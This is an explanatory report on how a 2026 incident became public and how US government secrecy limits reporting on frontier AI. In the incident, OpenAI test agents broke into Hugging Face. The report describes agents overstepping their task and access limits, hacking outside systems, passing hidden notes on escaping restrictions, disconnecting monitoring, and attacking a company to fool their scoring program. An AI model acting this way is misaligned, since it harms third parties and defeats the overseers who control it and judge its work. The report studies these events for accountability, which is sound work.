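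Hugging Face became less independent as a source after 21 July. OpenAI's announcement included praise from Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, and offered his company special access to OpenAI's models for security work. OpenAI also contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem, though code and evidence from Hugging Face's own systems made it more technical than anything OpenAI released. In August Delangue told Fortune that constantly monitoring agents was "101" and that he did not know why an AI company would not do it.

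### Questions from reporters and rivals

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Wall Street Journal that the intruder had been browsing cybersecurity datasets and had ignored anything a human thief could sell. The Journal also reported that the models seemed to have been on the internet for several days before anyone stopped them. OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of working out what had happened, although the Tom's Hardware headline *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* suggests it withheld the news. For most of those ten days OpenAI didn't know, which is arguably worse than withholding the news for a company that says it can supervise its models.

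At a round table on 23 July, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, saying that the investigation was still going on. The next day, in the Fortune article *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Forlini (2026) collected complaints from well-informed critics. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wanted far more detail. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left for a competitor, asked for a transcript of what the agents had done. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, posted 13 points to investigate.

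That day OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. It had already said on 21 July that it would share more once its investigation was complete, so the demands cannot fully explain the promise, though they may have affected how much it published and how soon.

At least three things may have prompted OpenAI's disclosure of 28 July. Hugging Face had just published its post-mortem, which OpenAI had helped with and must have expected. (Fortune dates the post-mortem to 27 July in one article and 29 July in another, but the second date is wrong, since its reporter had read it on the evening of the 28th.) Toner and the others were still waiting for answers. And Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, writes that Reuters reported on the 28th that Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, said OpenAI's agent had accessed its systems too.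 She does not say whether Reuters or OpenAI published first.

OpenAI also admitted to less than much of the coverage implied. Its agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four services. They used two of the accounts in the attack and only read data in the other two. Fortune later wrote that the agents had "breached" four services, although OpenAI said it had found no damage beyond the accounts. Hugging Face had to amend its post-mortem to clarify that Modal's platform was never hacked. A Modal customer had left an application open to anyone on the internet.

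The same update said that no model planned for release had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. This statement was accurate but carefully limited to that attack. The August report added that on 19 July agents running on another model had regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own network. That model was not meant for release either, but it came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next product.

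On 29 July reporters at the Capitol asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the company's agents might have hacked other systems. "There could be, yeah," he answered.

### What insiders said, and when they stopped

Some of the best reporting relied on people inside or close to OpenAI. In late July Reuters cited three people who said that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's restrictions. One of them said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton's column in the newsletter Platformer, quotes the passage, including Reuters' warning that it could not link these events to the attack. According to Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident" and that its staff were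 unsurprised when one happened.

OpenAI confirmed part of this on 5 August, when two employees spoke at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. They said agents had left messages for one another in the months before the attack, which Forlini (2026) made the headline of *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*. Willison calls the talk a last-minute addition. The leaks to Reuters had already made the messages public, but they may not have been the reason for the talk. OpenAI says it wanted to share what it had learned with other companies.

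The evidence that employees then went quiet is thin. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026), an anonymous former employee said that friends still at OpenAI had become tight-lipped, as they usually did in a crisis. He thought the company had likely told staff not to discuss the incident with anyone. This is one man's account of other people's behaviour, and the instruction is his guess. Such an instruction is still plausible, because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and its agents had done something that would be a crime if a person did it.

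### OpenAI's August report

The company's report of 26 August is an incident report, an account of a failure that a developer files with an authority or publishes. (Whether the law required OpenAI to file one is a separate question.) It is 37 pages long, and its most damaging section is about the weeks before the attack:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and getting onto the internet against the rules.
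- On 27 June an alert led staff to agents that were using OpenAI's internal software in the same way. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had made that software crash, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
- By the next day agents were on the internet again.

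OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the report, says the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused mainly on the missed signals. This was a reasonable choice and a sign of independence, since OpenAI's summary put more emphasis on the incident as a "warning shot" for the world.

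The report does not explain why the warning in May never reached the people who needed it in July. OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. It identified one affected company only as "Organization 1". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had also left out the instructions it gave the agents and did not answer when she asked about them. She criticised the lack of code and of the agents' own messages, but the complaint about the messages is only partly fair, because the summary quotes many of them.

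OpenAI said it withheld information because the investigation was unfinished and, in the outside investigators' case, to protect its intellectual property. Unlike Macmillan after Windscale, it did not claim that publishing the rest would harm the nation.

### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. It is an outside evaluator, an organisation that independently tests a developer's AI systems or investigates its incidents. On 28 July METR publicly called for independent investigations of cases like this one, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A day later it had an agreement with OpenAI. The two had probably been talking before then, so the public call may have helped METR's case without being what persuaded OpenAI.

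Two METR researchers and Greenblatt, who had posted his list of questions a few days earlier, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Greenblatt had wanted to know whether OpenAI's unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, had worked together. They had, but the research model accounted for roughly 95 percent of the agents involved.

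The investigators also corrected the widely repeated account of the motive. OpenAI had said in July that its models broke in to get the answers to the test. The Journal compared them to high-school students hacking a textbook company to cheat on an exam, in a passage that OODA Loop's *How the Futuristic Hack by Rogue OpenAI Models Unfolded* reproduces. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the program. Reporters could not have discovered this from the companies' announcements, because it required transcripts of the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI had.

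OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. The researchers could not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, the quality of its safeguards or how it handled the affair. These subjects included most of what a reporter would want to know about the company's conduct. OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while a private version of the report had more than 100. The researchers made some of the changes in emphasis and tone that OpenAI suggested.

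METR acknowledges the effect of these terms. It wrote that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its worry about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Another weakness is that the researchers relied for much of the analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, because they could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days. METR could not rule out that the model had misled them.

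OpenAI deserves some credit for twice inviting the researchers back and giving them more data after they had pointed out gaps. METR took no payment apart from about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, and it praised the arrangement as an excellent precedent. A reader who commented on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong was less impressed. He wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have, and thought the law should require this after serious incidents.

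### Did the press repeat OpenAI's story?

Many critics thought journalists had accepted a dramatic story that suited OpenAI. The first headlines partly support them. According to ndurner's *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, Deutsche Welle wrote that a model "went rogue" and TIME asked how OpenAI had "lost control". Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* opened by describing the agent as running "amok".

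A widely shared LinkedIn post, quoted by The National (2026), objected that the press was discussing rogue models instead of what OpenAI had done. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel says that such storytelling works because journalists are on deadline. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, adds that if he had committed a computer crime, lawyers rather than his marketing team would have written his press release.

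Klonick (2026), a law professor, makes the most careful version of this argument in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*. She says OpenAI described a failure of its own controls as proof of how capable its models were, so its apology also worked as an advertisement, though she does not think the company staged anything. Her main worry is the legal response. Within two days of OpenAI's admission, two members of Congress had proposed a bill requiring AI companies to be able to shut down their models. Klonick thinks the bill addresses the danger as OpenAI described it, a machine that is too powerful. She would prefer compulsory incident reports and independent audits, which treat AI companies as ordinary firms that cut corners.

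Newton rejects the marketing theory as "ridiculous", since OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and ended up involving the police. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. In *Should we be worried about the Hugging Face hack?*, the media writer Mathew Ingram also finds a stunt very unlikely. Their argument counts against the view that OpenAI wanted the incident to happen, but it is hardly relevant to Klonick's objection, which is only to how OpenAI described the incident afterwards.

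Straight Arrow's claim that national media mostly used OpenAI's framing rests on two headlines, one of which begins with "OpenAI says" and so at least attributes the account to the company. Other outlets were sceptical from the start. The Stack's *OpenAI has tough questions to answer on Hugging Face attack* called the first announcement "exceptionally detail-thin". TechCrunch traced the hack to a human mistake in setting up the test, in an article that the blog post *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems* recommends to newsrooms. The complaint seems fair for the first two or three days of general news coverage, but it is much less fair to the Journal, Reuters, Fortune and the security press, which kept looking for what OpenAI had not said.

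### Were the agents rogue?

Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* asked two experts whether the agent had gone "rogue", a word the magazine's first article had used freely. Alan Woodward, who teaches cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said it had not, because it did what it was asked to do, though by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, said the word fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, without any malice.

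Cal Newport, a computer scientist, made Woodward's case more strongly. He said that ExploitGym systems exist to break into computers, that the attack revealed no surprising ability, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. At the end of July, The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reported that security researchers thought the attack was noisy and its techniques were old.

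They all wrote before the reports of 26 August, which favour Hobbhahn's view. Each agent had been instructed to use one particular flaw in one particular program. Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task and went ahead anyway, while a few refused. Hundreds of agents had divided the work among themselves, whereas Newport had imagined a single system following an odd plan. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gave her personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a "major warning shot", so the alarming language did not come only from OpenAI's publicists.

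But the same reports support the charge of sloppiness, since staff had seen warning signs for six weeks and restarted the tests on 7 July, a day before the agents got out. "Rogue" fairly describes what the agents did but poorly explains why they were able to do it. A reporter who relies on that word alone will not ask who decided to resume the tests.

Fortune reported that many people praised OpenAI for its candour. By August the praise had some basis, because OpenAI had disclosed the decision of 27 June, which a company that cared only about its image would have left out. The first announcement deserved the praise much less, because apart from OpenAI's own guilt, it contained little that Hugging Face could not have discovered or reported itself.

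### Anthropic's three cases, and how long the story lasted

According to Fortune, the attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three unrelated cases of its models doing similar things. Willison (2026) mentioned an embarrassing incident at Anthropic as early as 31 July. This is the clearest example of one disclosure leading to another. Anthropic's disclosure also gave OpenAI some relief, because Fortune could now describe the affair as an industry-wide problem.

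Nobody appears to have published a count of articles about the incident, so it is impossible to say how far coverage had fallen by December 2026 or to compare its decline with those after Fukushima and Monju. Coverage was still active six weeks after Hugging Face's announcement. Emily Forlini alone wrote at least five articles for Fortune between 24 July and 26 August. Major disclosures in that time were never more than three weeks apart, so editors kept getting new reasons to return to the story. The supply of news depended heavily on OpenAI, which chose the dates of most of these disclosures. Its unfinished review of how it responds to incidents could provide another.

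## The United States government restricts what it publishes about frontier AI, 2026

About a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the White House told the federal unit that tests frontier AI to stop publishing its results. Reporters covering the attack could compare findings from OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR, but they had no new government assessment. By December the administration was also withholding its rules for testing models, and had reportedly asked two companies to pause research into breaking encryption.

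### What CAISI tested and what it published

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. The Trump administration renamed the institute but continued the testing.

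Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what a model could do at its most dangerous. New agreements that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also provided for testing in classified settings.

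The public saw far fewer than 40 reports. A letter published by Senator Budd's office (2026) cites two, from September 2025 and May 2026, both on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. There were probably others, but anyone writing about an American model would have learned more from the developer's own safety documents. Even those included little of CAISI's work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses found by Britain's AI Security Institute, which has almost six times CAISI's funding, and none found by CAISI.

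Officials had also held back test results before anyone mentioned national security. In October 2024, about 40 researchers attacked several AI systems at an event run by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. NIST never released the finished report. People familiar with it said the agency wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies had also been very difficult under Biden.

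### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order on AI and security that invites developers to give the government access to certain new models up to 30 days before other partners get them. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

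The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to devise a way of measuring how well models can hack, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". It also set up a clearinghouse where companies and operators of critical infrastructure can find and repair software flaws together, according to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott.

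The order, as quoted in Budd's letter, calls for a "classified benchmarking process". It lets the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The hacking tests and their results can therefore be secret by law, with penalties for anyone who leaks them. Classifying these tests did not require CAISI to stop reporting on its other research, such as its work on biological weapons, but a separate instruction did.

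### The instruction to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal revealed on 9 June, citing people familiar with the matter, that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the administration put the order into effect. The story, which Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, links the halt to growing concern about models like Mythos that can carry out cyberattacks. CAISI continued testing and passing its findings to other agencies.

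The Journal's sources also described a struggle over who controls testing. Some officials took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say, and complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but did not explain the halt. Cairncross may well have been worried about Mythos and also wanted more control, but the people who described his motives were probably not all neutral.

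Security is a less convincing explanation for another deletion. In May the Commerce Department had taken down its web page announcing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and the Journal's sources said White House officials had ordered the removal. The announcement contained no test results, and Edwards's article about it was already online.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd supported the NSA's new role. He favoured publishing tests mainly because he thought it helped American researchers and warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese models, and much less as a way to hold American companies to account. OpenAI also wanted a stronger CAISI, so the pressure to silence it evidently didn't come from every company it tested.

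CAISI had still not resumed publication on 8 November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. There was no sign of a change by early December. By then the administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it had no permanent head. The White House had forced out one director in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that the White House would soften the staff's findings to please the industry, while others thought a closer connection to Trump might bring more money.

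Some useful information from CAISI's work still reaches the public through companies. In October Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, published a test it had developed with CAISI. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and Scale tried it on about 30 models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

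### A rulebook shown only to companies

On 4 August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to present the testing framework that the June order had called for. The companies agreed to it. The administration then said it would not publish the framework.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on sources and other press reports. The framework reportedly applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, although one source said nobody had clearly defined either condition. Developers submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, during which it stays in a high-security environment and the company's own employees have limited access to it. Such a rule would matter to anyone investigating the Hugging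 Face attack, since most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI was using only internally.

Smaller companies objected that the framework could put them at a commercial disadvantage. Models whose weights anyone can download seem to fall outside it, which spares their makers a review. But customers might come to prefer models that appear to have government approval, and a small company can't tell how to qualify if it hasn't seen the rules. Nolan's source said that only a handful of firms had taken part in the discussions. The exclusion also seems to cover the downloadable Chinese models that worry US officials most.

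Safety advocates had a different complaint. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, compared AI testing to bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. He argued in a statement published in Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* that rules known only to the companies cannot restrain them. Like Carson, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, had not read the framework, but he objected to it for nearly the opposite reason, calling it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

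The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, the law under which 19,000 pages on Hanford were released in 1986. The government quickly handed over 132 pages with almost everything blacked out, and the lawsuit continues. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in the pages beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions.

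### The accord of 29 September

The administration's next agreement with the industry was more public. On 29 September Trump and leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Qazinform's *Trump announces Super Intelligence Force to coordinate US AI policy*, he then formed a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, and its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

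On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Reporters will soon be able to ask each company who its auditor is, and a company that can't name one in January will have missed a public deadline. The announced terms do not include a promise to publish the auditors' findings, so what the press learns will depend largely on the contracts. METR's August agreement with OpenAI allowed a public report but excluded the company's handling of the incident. An auditor who reports only to the company's board would give the press even less information.

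### The NSA's request about cryptography

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in a practical amount of time. In late November 2026, rumours spread that AI had solved one of these problems. The journal Nature reported on the rumours on 26 November, and by the weekend people were speculating about RSA-2048, a widely used encryption system.

The facts came out in stages and were easy to confuse. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers about lattice cryptography, a newer type designed to resist quantum computers. It had shown them to outside cryptographers two weeks earlier, and they found that the new method needed far too much computing power to break real systems, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*. On 2 December the NSA and two other government bodies announced that AI discoveries did affect some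 cryptography already in use. They saw no immediate, widespread threat and did not identify the methods affected.

The next day The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to small teams in close contact with the agency. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which summarises other reports, says the request followed a discovery separate from Anthropic's four papers. Ollie Whitehouse, a senior British cybersecurity official, confirmed this discovery was "new" and "valid".

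In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that they had each found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said they had told the government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They justified continued testing as a way to give defenders time and did not mention a request to pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

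The reason for withholding the methods is obvious, but withholding the dates is harder to justify. Reporters could use the dates to work out how long the companies and the government had known before they warned anyone, which is one of the first things to ask after any incident. A rival might also use them to estimate how much effort the search had taken, so there is some security argument for withholding them, but it is much weaker.

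The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, separates delaying the disclosure of a discovery from slowing discovery itself. She accepts that researchers should hold back a dangerous result while people assess it and repair their systems, and she wants AI companies to coordinate with security agencies. But she opposes slowing legitimate research, because nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Her distinction is still a good one, and it matters to the press because reporters can later examine a weakness that a company was slow to disclose, whereas a weakness that nobody looks for may first become known through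 an attack.

The NSA's history with encryption standards is a particular reason to be uneasy about its part in these decisions. Documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the agency had created a flawed random number generator and pushed it into an official NIST standard. NIST withdrew its recommendation of the generator the following year. According to Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026), the House of Representatives voted 383 to 43 in 2015 to stop NIST from using its funds to work with the NSA on altering such standards, but the provision did not become law. This history makes the NSA a poor sole judge of when the public should hear about weak encryption, though it doesn't show that the agency is hiding anything improper now.

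### Good reasons to keep AI findings secret

The new cryptographic weaknesses are a strong reason for secrecy. A software company can often repair an ordinary flaw within days, but these weaknesses are in the mathematics, so everyone who relies on it has to switch to a different system. OpenAI and Anthropic have more skilled engineers than most banks or hospitals, and even they expect the switch to take until the first half of 2027. Publishing a working method now would let attackers use it throughout that period. Even naming the weak system could help a hostile government decide where to direct its own AI models.

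A model that finds software flaws better than any existing tool will help both defenders and attackers. If power companies and hospitals get it a month early, they can repair some of the flaws before criminals start looking. A detailed public report on what the model had broken into would remove much of that advantage. The government may also want a head start for its own hacking, which it would keep private anyway, as a column in Semafor points out.

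The same column argues that secrecy about the tests matters little because they are still so immature. It compares AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which people flew long before anyone knew how to make them safe. An early test can easily miss a dangerous ability, and a government report would make the result look more certain than it was. Test questions also lose their value once developers can train models on them, which is why Scale held back the data for its chemistry test. Since nobody can force a developer to hand over a model with its safeguards removed, companies might presumably stop cooperating if every unflattering result were published.

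These reasons apply mostly to technical detail, which is much easier to justify withholding than the facts of an incident or a decision. In 1954 American officials had a real secret in the chemistry of Castle Bravo's ash but also denied what the ash had done to people. The information that the government withheld in 2026 is similarly mixed:

| Information | Best reason to withhold it | Limits of that reason |
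|---|---|---|
| A method for breaking encryption or a computer system | Attackers could use it | Ends once users have switched or repaired their systems |
| Test questions | Developers could train models on them | Ends when the testers retire the questions |
| A summary of what a model can do | It may show attackers which model to steal or misuse | Much weaker after release, when outsiders can test the model themselves |
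| Which models the framework covers | Developers might keep a model just below the threshold | The biggest developers have already been briefed |
| A decision to delay or reject a model | It hints that the model has a dangerous ability | Does not cover who made the decision, or whether they followed the test results |
| An instruction to stop publishing | None that officials have explained | |

The immaturity of the tests is a weak reason to keep the framework unpublished. If the rules contain little worth hiding, the government would lose little by publishing them, and outside researchers could point out the mistakes. Agencies can also publish uncertain results and state the uncertainty plainly. Eurasia Review gives the example of an asteroid in February 2025. The European Space Agency put the chance of an impact at 2.8 percent, then cut it to 0.001 percent a week later as better observations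 came in. Secrecy makes such updates harder in cryptography, but the agencies could still publish dated statements of what they knew, what they were keeping confidential and what people should do.

Which encryption is weak may not stay secret for long anyway, because defenders have to act on the weakness. On 3 December, a day after the government's warning, Google and Mozilla announced that they were moving away from P-256, a widely used system, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. This doesn't prove that P-256 is the weak system, but it makes P-256 an obvious place to look first.

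In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) wishes that everyone had waited for Anthropic's papers instead of spreading alarm. She is right about those papers, since the outside reviewers needed time and their conclusion was reassuring. But OpenAI and Anthropic had another discovery that affected encryption in use, and the rumours, though wrong in their details, were closer to the truth than silence would have been. Waiting works well when a publication date is coming, but CAISI's readers had been waiting for six months without one.

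### What reporters lose without a public baseline

A public baseline is a measurement that anyone can compare with official or company claims, such as Japan's daily count of condemned tuna in 1954. CAISI's baseline was never that good. CAISI published so little about American models that the halt took away little that the press was already using. The main loss is the reports CAISI might have written during a year when AI agents from several companies broke into other people's systems.

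The government's own decisions are hard to judge without those reports. In the first half of 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Mythos a few days before it went offline, but that the outcome depended mostly on a contest for influence among people close to Trump. Even a short published evaluation would have let reporters ask whether the evidence supported the decision. The problem apparently extends beyond these two models. According to Freedom Bunker, Axios reported on 6 December that the NSA vets unreleased models far more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Axios compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

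Britain's institute shows that a government tester can publish the facts of an incident, including its own role. In August it disclosed that during its tests two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. It also acknowledged that it had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, as Nolan reports. American reporters can use the institute's findings on American models, but only for models it chooses to test and write about.

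Anonymous sources have filled part of the gap. Unnamed insiders told the Journal about the June halt and gave Nolan details of the framework, and two former officials told the Associated Press about the informal reports to the White House. The public knows about several of the restrictions mainly because of these leaks. But officials who leak usually care about the outcome, and readers can't check their motives as they could check the method in a published test. The leaks so far have also been mostly about who was fighting over CAISI, and have not included what its tests have found since June.

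## How facts about AI incidents reach reporters

CAISI publishes nothing about American models, so a reporter who wants to check a company's account of an AI incident needs other sources. Companies have to report some incidents to governments, outside evaluators examine others, and employees sometimes talk. A newsroom also has to pay someone to pursue the story, often for months.

### What the law makes companies report

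California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of frontier AI to report "critical safety incidents", which all three laws define identically. Within days of OpenAI's admission, Arnold and Llerena applied this definition to the attack on Hugging Face and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to report it (*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

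| What the state laws make reportable | Does the July attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Somebody steals, alters or gets into a model's weights without permission, causing death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody was injured |
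| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear |

An incident has to meet every condition in the last row. Arnold and Llerena thought the condition about tests was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skills on set tasks, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, because the agents had got around their restrictions to finish a test with stolen information, but the public did not know in July whether they had tried to hide it. Catastrophic risk looked hardest to establish, since the attack cost little money and was far from one that kills 50 people.

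Information released in August strengthens the case that the incident involved deception. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool OpenAI's scoring program, and fooling that program is closer to deceiving the developer than stealing answers would be. OpenAI's lawyers could still argue that a scoring program is neither a control nor a monitor.

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so its deadline would have been 4 August, three weeks before it and METR published their findings. Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that a report is supposed to start an investigation, but a company often needs that investigation to tell whether a model was deceiving it or whether the danger has grown.

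A California report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that its staff had seen warning signs since late May, which these requirements did not cover.

Reporters cannot get the reports under California's public records law, because SB 53 exempts them. From January 2027, the agency will publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. The summary will give reporters an occasion to write about incidents, but it will not identify the companies involved. New York's law also takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and the reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Arnold and Llerena also criticise state laws that limit what officials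 may pass on from companies' assessments of their internal AI use, because they think a discovery that matters to national security is of little use if it stays inside one agency in Illinois.

The European Union asks for more detail. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. Reports under the code should cover the chain of events, the root cause and any near misses. The attack on Hugging Face arguably counts as a serious cybersecurity breach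 under the code. But the Act regulates models that companies have put on the European market, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

The press is unlikely to see a European report either, because Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) lets the Commission share such information with foreign governments that have signed confidentiality agreements. American officials could therefore one day learn about an American company's accident from the Commission without American reporters finding out.

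### The case for confidential reports

Arnold and Llerena want much broader reporting duties and accept confidentiality in return. Companies will resist a broad duty if every report exposes their intellectual property. A duty can also penalize the most careful companies if it covers only what a developer's own risk assessment finds, because a developer can then avoid reporting by assessing less. Letting companies report anonymously or in combined figures reduces some of that temptation. Pilots' unions made a similar argument against publishing the Fukushima plant manager's testimony.

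Arnold and Llerena think governments should still be able to publish incident information where appropriate. They note that outsiders, including academics, sceptics and employees of rival companies, asked many of the best questions about the July attack, and could do so only because the facts were public.

The reasons for confidentiality justify keeping much of a report's contents private, at least for a while, but they are much weaker reasons to hide that the report exists. A public list of reports showing only the company's name and the date would tell attackers almost nothing, and it would let a reporter ask the company what had happened.

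A lawsuit has already revealed more than the reporting laws would have. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and misleading people about safety. In the complaint, he disclosed that OpenAI had told his office it lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. He also alleged that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

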